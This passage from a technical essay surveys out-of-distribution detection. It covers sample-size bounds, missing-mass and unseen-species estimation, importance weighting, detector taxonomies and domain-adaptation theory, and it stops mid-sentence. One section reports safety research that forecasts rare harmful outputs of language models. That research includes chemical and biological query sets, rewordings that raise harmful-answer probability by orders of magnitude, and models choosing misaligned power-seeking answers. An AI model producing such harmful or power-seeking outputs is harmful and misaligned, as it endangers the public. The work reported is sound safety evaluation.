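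The hidden gap explains the row on disjoint supports. A minimum distance τ between the supports rules out such gaps, because the empty space around any OOD point would then be wide enough for a large sample to reveal.

Smooth densities have a similar effect without a strict gap. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits the difference in density between two points to C times their distance raised to a fixed power γ. If the OOD density is zero at an ID point, it must stay low nearby, so the algorithm can accept a small neighbourhood of each training sample at little risk. If the ID density is the smooth one, it must fade near the OOD support, so the algorithm loses little ID data by accepting only regions with many samples. The constants C and γ must be known in advance.

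A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if the ID support is convex, the algorithm can safely accept everything inside the outline formed by stretching a string around the training samples. This works well on a line, where one sample size suffices for all domains. In two dimensions it can fail badly when nearly all the ID data lie on the edge of a disc, because the outline is then a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners and misses almost every new ID input. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this case out, since an edge has no area and so no probability. But the data can still be concentrated in a thin ring just inside the edge, and the algorithm needs more samples as the ring gets thinner.

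Garov and Chaudhuri's "no free lunch" theorem shows why the size limit matters. They extend VC dimension to domain spaces, defining it as the largest number of inputs that the possible domains can divide between ID and OOD supports in every possible way. If this number has no limit and probability can be distributed freely within each support, no single sample size works for all domains.

For example, suppose there are 3,000 far-apart clusters, and that the ID data occupy 2,000 of them equally and the OOD data the other 1,000. A sample of 1,000 inputs reveals at most 1,000 ID clusters. At best, the 2,000 unseen clusters are then half ID and half OOD, and the sample gives no way to distinguish them. If half the traffic is OOD, accepting the unseen clusters gives a risk of 50%, and flagging them gives 25%. In general, the risk is at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2. A larger sample would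 help in this example, but for any sample size there is a domain with three times as many clusters. Limiting the size of the ID support removes this difficulty when τ is fixed, because a bounded region can hold only a limited number of separate clusters.

### A learner for separated supports

When the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart, the learning algorithm accepts every point within τ of a training sample and flags everything else. An accepted point is too close to a known ID point to be OOD, so the OOD error is zero.

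Suppose the ID data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, τ = 0.1, and the training samples are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The algorithm accepts values from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 1.0. It wrongly flags the other 40% of the ID data. More training samples fill in the missing intervals.

To find how many samples suffice, Garov and Chaudhuri cover the space around one ID point with small cubes whose diagonals have length τ. If the ID support has a diameter of at most R in d dimensions, the number of cubes is at most about

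M = (2√d R/τ)^d.

One sample in a cube is enough for the algorithm to accept the whole cube. Cubes that each hold less than ε/M of the ID probability contribute less than ε to the error in total, so the algorithm can afford to miss them. The chance that N samples all miss a given heavier cube is at most exp(−εN/M), and the chance that they miss at least one heavier cube is at most M exp(−εN/M). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives

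N = (M/ε) ln(M/δ).

The paper's formula has ε inside the logarithm, but the derivation gives δ. With R = 1, τ = 0.1 and both ε and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 2,400 samples in one dimension, 155,000 in two and 9 × 10^20 in ten.

These figures are upper limits for the worst possible ID distribution. Only cubes that contain ID data matter, so if real data occupy a small part of the space, far fewer samples may be enough. Fang and colleagues prove that a common type of detector, based on the distance to nearby training examples, also converges to the best rule when the supports are separated and the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region. They leave open the case of near OOD data, where the distributions may overlap.

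### Which assumptions the developer can check

Detectors often work well on standard benchmarks, which seems at odds with the many impossibility results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as separation between ID and OOD inputs, and that practical tests are closer to an average case than to the worst case their theory considers. Both explanations are plausible, but Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results generally fall short of explaining this success.

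An average-case approach still requires a judgment about which OOD distributions are likely, and no amount of ID data can provide it. In the example with inputs a, b and c, a developer who thinks domain 2 has a probability below one third should accept b, because accepting it then has a lower expected loss than flagging it, and should otherwise flag it.

Separation is also hard to confirm from benchmarks. Any two finite collections with no image in common are some minimum distance apart, and collecting more images can only reduce that distance. A measured gap is therefore an upper limit on τ, but the algorithm needs a lower limit. This problem applies to ImageNet (ID) and ImageNet-O (OOD), which Garov and Chaudhuri cite as an example of geometric separation. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) gives another reason for caution, reporting that detectors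 of the time quickly approached random performance on realistic, high-dimensional images.

A developer can use ID data to partly test some of the other assumptions. One check is whether nearly all ID inputs lie within a given distance of a central point. If none of 3,000 fresh ID inputs lies beyond that distance, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of ID data do, by the same formula used for the wait for rare events. Convexity is doubtful for photographs, because the average of two photographs looks like a double exposure, which is rarely a normal ID input. Smoothness of the ID density is harder to judge, because a sample can reveal sharp changes on a large scale but cannot rule out changes finer than the spacing between its points.

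The remaining assumptions concern P_out, so ID data cannot confirm them. They include the separation of the supports, the smoothness of the OOD density, the compatibility of possible OOD distributions and the OOD share. A wrong guess may also go unnoticed. For example, if a developer sets τ to 0.1 but OOD inputs occur 0.03 away from the ID data, the algorithm will accept more of these inputs as the training set grows and the accepted region fills out, while its measured ID error continues to fall.

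Fresh in-distribution data can show how many false alarms a distance threshold of τ causes, but not how many out-of-distribution inputs lie within τ of a training example.

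## Estimating what a sample has not shown

A sample of recorded traffic includes some OOD requests, but it can miss requests that are too rare to have turned up and those that will arrive only after the traffic changes, as when a bank launches a new product. Statisticians have good tools for estimating how much rare traffic a sample has missed, and these assume little more than that requests are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A change in the traffic breaks that assumption, so estimating what will arrive afterward requires extra information about how the new traffic relates to the old.

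### The probability of unseen types

Suppose somebody sorts n recorded requests by intent. The missing mass is the total probability of all intents that do not appear among them, which is also the chance that the next request has a new intent. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give its expected value as

E[missing mass] = Σ p_s (1 − p_s)^n,

where p_s is the probability of intent s. Each intent is absent from the sample with probability (1 − p_s)^n, and if absent it contributes p_s.

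The developer doesn't know any p_s, so this formula gives no estimate by itself. While working on the Enigma cipher, Alan Turing devised an estimate that doesn't require the p_s, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by n.

This works because each request in the sample can be treated as if it had arrived last. If its intent occurs nowhere else in the sample, it would have brought a new intent. The share of requests whose intent occurs exactly once therefore estimates how often a new request brings a new intent. The expected value of this estimate is Σ p_s (1 − p_s)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass of a sample of n − 1 requests. For large n, the difference between this and the expected missing mass of the full sample is negligible.

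If 300 intents each occur once in a sample of 10,000 requests, about 3% of future requests will have intents that the sample lacks. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of this estimator between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for a sample of n requests, so the typical error here is at most 0.8 percentage points.

The estimate gives the amount of unseen traffic, but not its content or the number of intents in it. The 3% could be questions about inheritance tax or attempts at fraud. It could consist of 300 intents with a probability of 0.01% each, or of 100,000 intents, each hundreds of times rarer. Both cases are consistent with a sample in which 300 intents appear once.

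The error of 0.8 points is also too large for some purposes. It hardly matters when the missing mass is 3%, but it is 80 times a missing mass of 0.01%, and the most harmful requests may be that rare. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can guarantee a small relative error, even with unlimited data.

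Counting types also works only if inputs repeat. Two photographs are almost never identical, so every photograph in a collection occurs once and the estimate would be 100%. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method by treating a point as unseen if no sampled point lies within a distance r of it. The estimate is then the share of sampled points with no other sampled point within r. The distance-based learner described earlier accepts inputs within τ of a training example, and a developer could use this method to estimate its false alarms without collecting new data.

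### How many new types will appear

The number of intents seen twice helps us tell whether there are a few hundred unseen intents or 100,000. In the example with intents of probability 0.01%, we would expect about 150 of them to occur twice in the sample. In the example with 100,000 unseen intents, we would expect almost none.

Statisticians have studied this kind of inference since the 1940s, when the naturalist Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story and give the answer in the form that Good and Toulmin later derived:

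118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

In general, if Φ_i is the number of species seen i times and the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the estimate is

U = tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

This works well when t is at most 1. For larger t, the powers of t grow quickly, so small chance variations in the counts dominate the result. With t = 2, for four more years of trapping, Corbet's table of 435 species gives about 8,400 new ones. Leaving out its last column, the six species he caught 15 times, changes the estimate to about minus 188,000. Neither can be right, because the rate of discovery falls over time and four years should bring at most about 2 × 118 = 236 new species.

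Efron and Thisted proposed a correction in 1976 that shrinks the later terms, and Orlitsky and colleagues proved that estimators of this kind work. Their version cuts the sum off at a random point and averages over the cut-offs, so that errors of opposite sign largely cancel. The mean squared error, divided by the square of the largest possible number of new species, is at most about n^(−1/t), up to a constant factor. With n = 10,000, n^(−1/t) is 0.0001 at t = 1, 0.01 at t = 2 and 0.1 at t = 4. Always guessing half the maximum gives an error of at most 0.25, so at t = 4 the estimator guarantees little more than that guess does.

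Orlitsky and colleagues also proved that no estimator can do much better. Extrapolation is reliable only up to a t proportional to log n, so a developer who wants to look twice as far ahead, relative to the size of the sample, has to square the sample size, for example from 10,000 requests to 100 million.

All these results assume that the old and new samples come from the same distribution. Corbet could use his counts to predict what he would catch in the same forests with the same traps, but not what he would catch in Borneo.

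### Reweighting a sample

A developer can sometimes correct for a known change in traffic. For the detector tested on public requests, finance is four times as common in the assistant's own unsupported traffic as in the public requests, and other subjects are a quarter as common. The correction mentioned earlier therefore counts each finance request as four requests and every other request as a quarter of one.

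This is importance weighting. To estimate the average of a quantity f under a new distribution Q from samples x₁, …, x_n of an old distribution P, the developer computes

(1/n) Σ f(x_i) q(x_i)/p(x_i),

where q and p are the two densities. Inputs that are more common under Q count for more, and the expected value of the result is exactly the average under Q.

This holds only if P can produce every input that Q can. If a tenth of the new traffic is in a language that never occurs in the old traffic, the calculation still returns a number, but it leaves out that tenth.

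The developer also has to know the ratio q/p, at least up to a constant factor. When P is the ID source and Q is the OOD source, q/p is the likelihood ratio from the first section, which is unknown for the same reason that detection is hard. Importance weighting therefore cannot supply the missing OOD distribution.

Even with shared support and a known ratio, the sample may be too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the required size is roughly exp(D). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over inputs drawn from Q. If P is N(0,1) and Q is N(d,1), then log(q/p) = dx − d²/2. Since x averages d under Q, the divergence is d²/2.

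| Shift d | Approximate sample size, exp(d²/2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 90 |
| 4 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 268,000 |
| 6 | 66 million |

These sizes are thresholds on a logarithmic scale and don't guarantee accuracy. At d = 5, half of Q lies above 5, but 268,000 draws from P have only about a 7% chance of including even one such value. The theorem therefore includes a margin that depends on how much log(q/p) varies. The standard deviation of log(q/p) under Q is d, so at d = 5 the margin is a factor of e⁵, or about 150, in either direction.

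Small shifts add up when inputs have many features. A shift of half a standard deviation in each of 100 independent features produces the same divergence as a shift of 5 standard deviations in one feature. If each of the 100 features shifts by a full standard deviation, the required sample size is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹.

A developer may not notice that the sample is too small. The usual check is the variance of the weighted values, but Chatterjee and Diaconis call it inherently unreliable. Inputs with enormous weights would raise the variance, but a small sample has not yet included them. Below the threshold, the method can fail even on the constant function f = 1. The true average is 1, but the estimate, which in this case is the average weight, is likely to be well below 1. When the developer knows the ratio exactly, an average weight far below 1 is therefore a warning that the sample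 is too small.

For a rare event, even an estimate of zero has an absolute error near zero, so a small absolute error is not enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar theorem for relative error, with Q restricted to the rare event. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sharpens this theorem into a single necessary and sufficient condition.

### Rare outputs of small language models

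Importance weighting is more useful when the researcher can choose the distribution to sample from. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, drawing each token (a word or part of one) independently. They then estimated how often a model would rank a particular token first as its next output.

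The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion). The estimation methods could use only 2¹⁶ model calls (about 65,000), so random sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

Two of the methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample more heavily around them, and use importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling. One changes each position in the text separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole texts. The weights are easy to calculate because the researchers defined the input distribution themselves.

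Two other methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs without finding any that produce the target. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The recombination is valid only if the parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

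The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors in log probability into typical error factors. A factor of 5 means the estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined internal states | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
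| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, but these figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Some estimates were zero, which makes the error infinite on a logarithmic scale, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who needs the estimates would not have those probabilities.

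*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that triggered them. Recombining internal states avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

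Parulekar and Liu's new method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be reached in nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. It was less biased than recombination and mostly had lower error when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. The new method depends on a distribution fitted to the internal states, and they trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

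### Forecasting from the highest scores

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, provides another way to estimate values beyond those in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws has a distribution with approximately one of three known shapes. If researchers can tell which shape applies, they can use the highest values in a small sample to estimate how high the values in a larger one will go.

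Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this to forecasting failures in a large deployment from a small safety test. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so even a query that always gets a safe answer in testing may have a small probability of getting a harmful one, which they call the query's elicitation probability, p. Because p is a probability rather than a pass-or-fail result, a test can use it to measure how close each query came to causing a failure.

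They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume its highest values follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes. In the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score that one query in n should exceed.

Suppose the line puts the highest p at e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million) among 100 queries and at e⁻⁸ (about one in 3,000) among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries halves −log p, so the forecast is e⁻⁴ (1.8%) for 10,000 queries and e⁻² (13.5%) for 100,000. A behaviour that the test would probably have missed could therefore occur repeatedly in use.

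In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They tested 100 to 1,000 queries on two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base models behind them, then used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer.

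The Gumbel forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This difference is important because an underestimate gives false reassurance. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

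Forecasts were better for the share of queries whose probability would exceed a set threshold. The error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the baseline. In a separate experiment, the team varied the instructions that set up a model as an assistant and forecast how likely it was to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that involved seeking power. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

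The choice of the Gumbel shape rests on an analogy with how language models improve during training, supported by the fit to data. The line depends on only ten points, and the deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasts for billions of queries would extend the line much further.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence. The team sampled answers from a modified version of each model that misbehaves more often, then used importance weights to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. When the team took Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were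 harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

They then had another model reword 309 of these requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in a test set and used it to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%, with good results. If they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, almost every request had versions in both sets, so the experiment tests forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests.

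### When deployment queries differ from the test

Both teams' forecasts rely on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they studied only this case. They hope future usage will often resemble past usage, but note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may put it to new purposes.

A small group of new users can make a forecast badly wrong. In the earlier example, the forecast for 100,000 queries was a highest probability of 13.5%. If, after the test, one query in 1,000 comes from a group whose wording gets a harmful answer half the time, the deployment will include about 100 such queries and about 50 harmful answers to them. No one could have predicted this from the ten highest test scores, however well they fitted a line.

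The forecast could fail even if this group had been there from the start. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 37% chance of including none from the group, and the line would then be fitted only to the other users. More testing would help with this, but if the group arrives after testing, the developer has to collect new data. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the forecast on live traffic, which can detect a change once it has begun.

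Wu and Hilton propose preparing for a change by testing on a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most K times the rate in the test. For example, if the failure rate in the test is one in a billion and K is one million, the rate in deployment is at most 0.1%.

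For text, K can be far too large for this to work. The models in the study have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a test that picks 20 tokens uniformly at random has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ of producing any particular sequence. If one such sequence made up 1% of deployment traffic, K would be about 10⁹², and the bound would be useful only for failure rates far below what these methods can estimate. A narrower test distribution makes K smaller for the inputs it covers, but K is infinite if deployment includes any input the test leaves out.

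## How research is sorted by the data it assumes

Estimates from recorded traffic do not cover inputs that the recording could not contain, so a developer who expects such inputs needs other data or an assumption. Researchers differ in which data they let a method use. Some train detectors on labelled OOD examples, some only on ID data, and some on whatever inputs arrive during deployment. Many of the field's category names are based on this choice, though this is rarely obvious from the names.

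### Detection methods by available data

Lang and colleagues use three classes for text: OOD data available, OOD data unavailable but ID labels available, and neither available.

If OOD data are plentiful, a developer can add an extra class for them, as Larson and colleagues did with their 151st intent, or train a separate classifier to tell ID from OOD. Another option is outlier exposure, which trains the model to give uncertain answers on OOD examples. If only a few examples are available, some methods use them as seeds to search for similar text elsewhere or generate variations.

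Lang and colleagues say that models trained on labelled OOD data usually perform well because the examples carry information about the OOD distribution. They weigh this against the drawbacks of collection described earlier, including selection bias when few examples are collected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the ID examples must contain no OOD inputs.

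Most research assumes labelled ID data and no OOD data. The labels help a model learn features that separate the known classes, and the detector then scores each input by the model's confidence or by the input's distance from those classes. This group also includes methods that generate artificial outliers. None of these methods requires collecting OOD data, but the link between the score, or the artificial outliers, and the inputs the system will receive is only an assumption.

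Unlabelled ID data suit tasks that have no classes to label, such as translation. Methods that use these data usually estimate their density or measure how well a model can reconstruct an input. Lang and colleagues note that language researchers rarely study this setting, which is more common in computer vision.

The line between "available" and "unavailable" OOD data is not entirely clear. Lang and colleagues count outlier exposure, which often trains on text from an unrelated collection, under available OOD data. Their unavailable category includes methods that take sentences from other collections as artificial outliers, though both kinds of method may use the same sentences.

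Outlier data described as "available" is therefore not necessarily representative. Outlier exposure usually uses a large, varied stand-in for the real outliers, such as web text, and even stand-ins can be scarce. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a factory that can record plenty of sound from healthy machines but may have only a small set of outlier sounds.

### Five names for neighbouring tasks

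Yang and colleagues sort by task instead. They ask whether the shift is covariate or semantic, whether the ID data have one class or several, whether the system must also classify ID inputs, and whether it sees all the data at once or trains first and meets new inputs later. The answers separate five tasks:

- Anomaly detection looks for departures from a normal state defined in advance, such as a flaw in a manufactured part.
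- Novelty detection looks for new classes and doesn't have to tell the known ones apart.
- Open-set recognition looks for new classes and also classifies inputs from the known ones.
- OOD detection usually has the same two aims as open-set recognition, but covers a wider range of problems and methods.
- Outlier detection picks the odd items out of a collection that is already complete, for example to clean a dataset.

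This scheme shows that papers that use different names for their tasks may be solving the same problem. Suppose a model trains on six of the ten handwritten digits and must detect the other four. Yang and colleagues give this as a benchmark for both novelty detection and open-set recognition, and the only difference is that open-set recognition also scores the model on telling the six known digits apart.

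Differences in data are harder to see than differences in aim, but they can matter more. Researchers in open-set recognition discourage extra training data because they want a theoretical guarantee about risk on unknown inputs. Researchers in OOD detection allow extra data, including collected outliers. If an OOD detector beats an open-set method on the same images, its extra data may be the reason.

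Outlier detection has the most direct access to P_out because its dataset already contains the outliers, though unlabelled. It is less clear what data anomaly detection assumes. Salehi and colleagues say that it assumes an unfiltered training set, which may include a few anomalies, whereas the neighbouring fields assume a clean one. Yang and colleagues start from a predefined normal state and mention only in passing that some authors allow abnormal training examples.

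Some methods are very sensitive to contamination. The distance-based learner described earlier accepts everything within τ of a training example, so a single cracked part in its training set makes it accept parts with similar cracks. Salehi and colleagues explain that anomaly detection methods filter the data during training, relying on the rarity of anomalies.

### Whether the model may be retrained

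In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) first sort methods by the user's access to the model. "Training-driven" methods shape how the model learns, while "training-agnostic" methods start from a trained model. They then divide each group by the data its methods use. Training-driven methods either use real OOD data or do without it. Training-agnostic methods either score each input separately, which Lu and colleagues call post-hoc detection, or adapt to unlabelled inputs that arrive during use.

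This division is useful to a company that has bought a model it cannot retrain, since a post-hoc score may be its only option. Unlike Lang and colleagues' classification, it also has a class for unlabelled deployment data.

But "training-agnostic" is a misleading name for some of these methods. Several that learn from deployment data update the model, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge the overhead of the additional training. Yang and colleagues discuss the same approach under outlier exposure, because it trains on a set that includes OOD inputs. Readers looking for methods that use deployment data therefore need to check both headings.

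All three surveys can also miss OOD data used for tuning. Most detectors have settings, such as how strongly to limit unusually high activations inside a network. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, note that researchers often choose these settings using a separate dataset they consider OOD. A detector tuned this way can be classed as ID-only even though it depends on OOD examples that may be unrepresentative.

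Mondal and colleagues propose a way to tune detectors using only the network's own training data. It consistently beat their baselines for detector families with many parameters and performed comparably for those with few.

### What each data regime assumes

No detector can work for every possible P_out, so methods in every regime must assume something about it, even when the developer has OOD examples. The table sorts methods by all the data they use, including data for tuning.

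| Data the developer has | What the method assumes about P_out | Typical method | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many labelled OOD examples | The examples represent future OOD inputs | Extra class for OOD inputs | Selection bias in the collection |
| A few labelled OOD examples | Other OOD inputs resemble the examples | Generating or finding similar examples | Kinds of input unlike any example |
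| Auxiliary outliers | Lessons from the stand-ins carry over to real OOD inputs | Outlier exposure | Learning to recognise the source of the outliers |
| ID data with class labels | OOD inputs lie far from the known classes, or resemble artificial outliers | Confidence or distance score | Confident answers on near OOD inputs |
| ID data without labels | OOD inputs fall where ID data are rare | Density or reconstruction score | OOD inputs in dense ID regions |
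| ID data and unlabelled deployment data | Future OOD inputs resemble the recorded ones | Training on the recorded mixture | Traffic that changes after the recording |

### Performing well on shifted data

Researchers in OOD generalization want a model to answer correctly on shifted inputs rather than reject them. They usually assume a covariate shift. The training data come from a source distribution, P_S, and the model has to work on a target distribution, P_T. In domain adaptation, the developer has some target data, usually unlabelled. In domain generalization, the developer has no target data and often trains on several source domains, hoping the model will also work on new ones.

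Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show what each kind of data can contribute. Their experiments use Amazon reviews, and the task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative. A developer might have labelled book reviews and want a classifier for reviews of kitchen goods. If R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the error rates of a rule h on source and target, then for every rule in a set H,

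R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(P_S, P_T) + λ.

The source error, R_S(h), requires labelled source data, which the developer has.

The divergence, d, requires only unlabelled inputs from both distributions, because it compares the rules in H with each other and not with the true labels. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs.

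The joint error, λ, is the lowest value of R_S(h) + R_T(h) that any single rule in H achieves. It measures how well one rule can work in both the source and target domains, and estimating it requires labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough of those data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½d, by the definition of d. Their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the source and target errors of h* sum to λ.

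To approximate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates them perfectly. If it misclassifies 30% of each, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, which adds 0.4 to the bound. With a source error of 10%, the bound on the target error is then 50% plus λ, which doesn't guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

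Even this is optimistic, because the bound needs an upper limit on d and the estimate is a lower limit. Estimating d from finite samples also adds a correction. For their classifiers, which have a VC dimension of 1,601, the correction is about 9.7 with 5,000 reviews from each domain, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the correction to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues say they have far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds. They use the theory to predict trends, such as higher error when the source is more distant, which their experiments confirm.

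The joint error, λ, is a deeper problem because collecting more unlabelled data does not reveal it. Suppose the source and target inputs have the same distribution but every label is reversed. A rule with no source error is then wrong on every target input, even though the divergence is zero. The failure shows up only in λ, which equals 1. For sentiment, Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible, which is plausible because reviewers praise books and saucepans in much the same words.

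New classes make λ large. If a tenth of target inputs belong to classes that no rule in H can output, every rule gets them wrong and λ is at least 0.1. The theorem covers two classes, but the same three steps work for more. Domain adaptation can ignore this case only because it assumes that the classes stay the same.

A few labelled target examples can help. Ben-David and colleagues combine them with source examples and derive how much weight each set should get. With the VC dimension above and a total divergence of 0.715, their formula gives the source data no weight once there are about 3,130 target examples, even if source data is unlimited. Source data adds a bias that more of it cannot remove, like the public requests in the earlier recall calculation.

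### Evaluation with labelled, unlabelled or no test data

The same three levels of access apply to evaluating a finished model. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by whether the test data have labels, lack labels or do not exist.

A developer with labelled test data can measure performance directly, but must not use that data to select the model. Yu and colleagues report that DomainBed, a benchmark for domain generalization, revealed gains that came from using test data to choose a model's settings. A method described as having no target data can therefore still benefit from such data, as can a detector tuned on it.

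When the test data is unlabelled, the developer has to predict the model's performance. Yu and colleagues give the example of a hospital in Guangzhou that wants to use a medical imaging model trained on patients in Beijing and Shanghai. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images scoring below it equals the model's error rate on those images. If the model is wrong on 10% of familiar images, and 10% of them score below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of the Guangzhou images then score below 0.7, the predicted error rate is 25%.

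This works only if confidence falls as errors rise. Yu and colleagues warn that confidence often doesn't fall when a group that was rare in training becomes common, because the model may have learned a shortcut that works for the training majority and apply it to the minority with full confidence. The gap corresponds to λ in the bound, since no one can tell from unlabelled images whether the old relationship between image and diagnosis still holds.

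With no target data, researchers study properties of the model or its training data. One approach computes the worst error over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Another finds the smallest shift that would raise the error to an unacceptable level. The results apply to deployment only if the real shift is of the kind and size considered, which the developer cannot check without target data.

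### When pretraining supplies the missing data

Large-scale pretraining makes all these categories harder to apply. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen many things a developer would call OOD, even if the developer supplied no OOD examples. Lang and colleagues cite a comparison in which pretrained language models detected OOD text best, while the other models often did worse than chance. They discuss these models in the category where OOD data is unavailable.

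Lu and colleagues treat large pretrained models separately and sort their uses by the number of ID examples. In the "zero-shot" setting, the developer supplies only the names of the ID classes, and a model trained on images and captions compares each image with those names. "Few-shot" methods also use some ID images.

Lu and colleagues write that few-shot methods often do better than zero-shot methods, but the results in their own table are more mixed. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as ID data and four other image collections as OOD data, the best of seven zero-shot methods has an average AUROC of 96.7%, and the best of three few-shot methods has 94.8%. The figures come from several papers, so the ranking is only suggestive. Still, the number of images a developer supplies is a poor guide to how much information a detector has.

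Yu and colleagues raise the same difficulty for OOD generalization. When a pretrained model does worse on test data, the drop may reflect how the test data differs from everything the model has learned from, rather than how it differs from the developer's training set. A researcher who doesn't know what was in the pretraining data cannot tell whether a test input is new to the model.

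## Detection without any outlier data

A developer with no OOD examples can still score each input by how well it fits the ID data. The calculation doesn't use an OOD distribution, but the choice of score implies an assumption about P_out, and the developer has to work out what that assumption is.

### Density and uniform noise

The simplest such score is the ID density. The developer fits a model of p_in to the training data and flags inputs that have low density under the model. Smyth and Bishop both connected this rule to a flat density for everything unknown, and comparing the rule with a classifier explains the connection.

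Suppose that every value in an input lies between 0 and 1, so that uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere. Now train a classifier to separate ID data from uniform noise, with noise making up a share π of the examples. The ideal classifier again outputs the posterior probability, which here simplifies to

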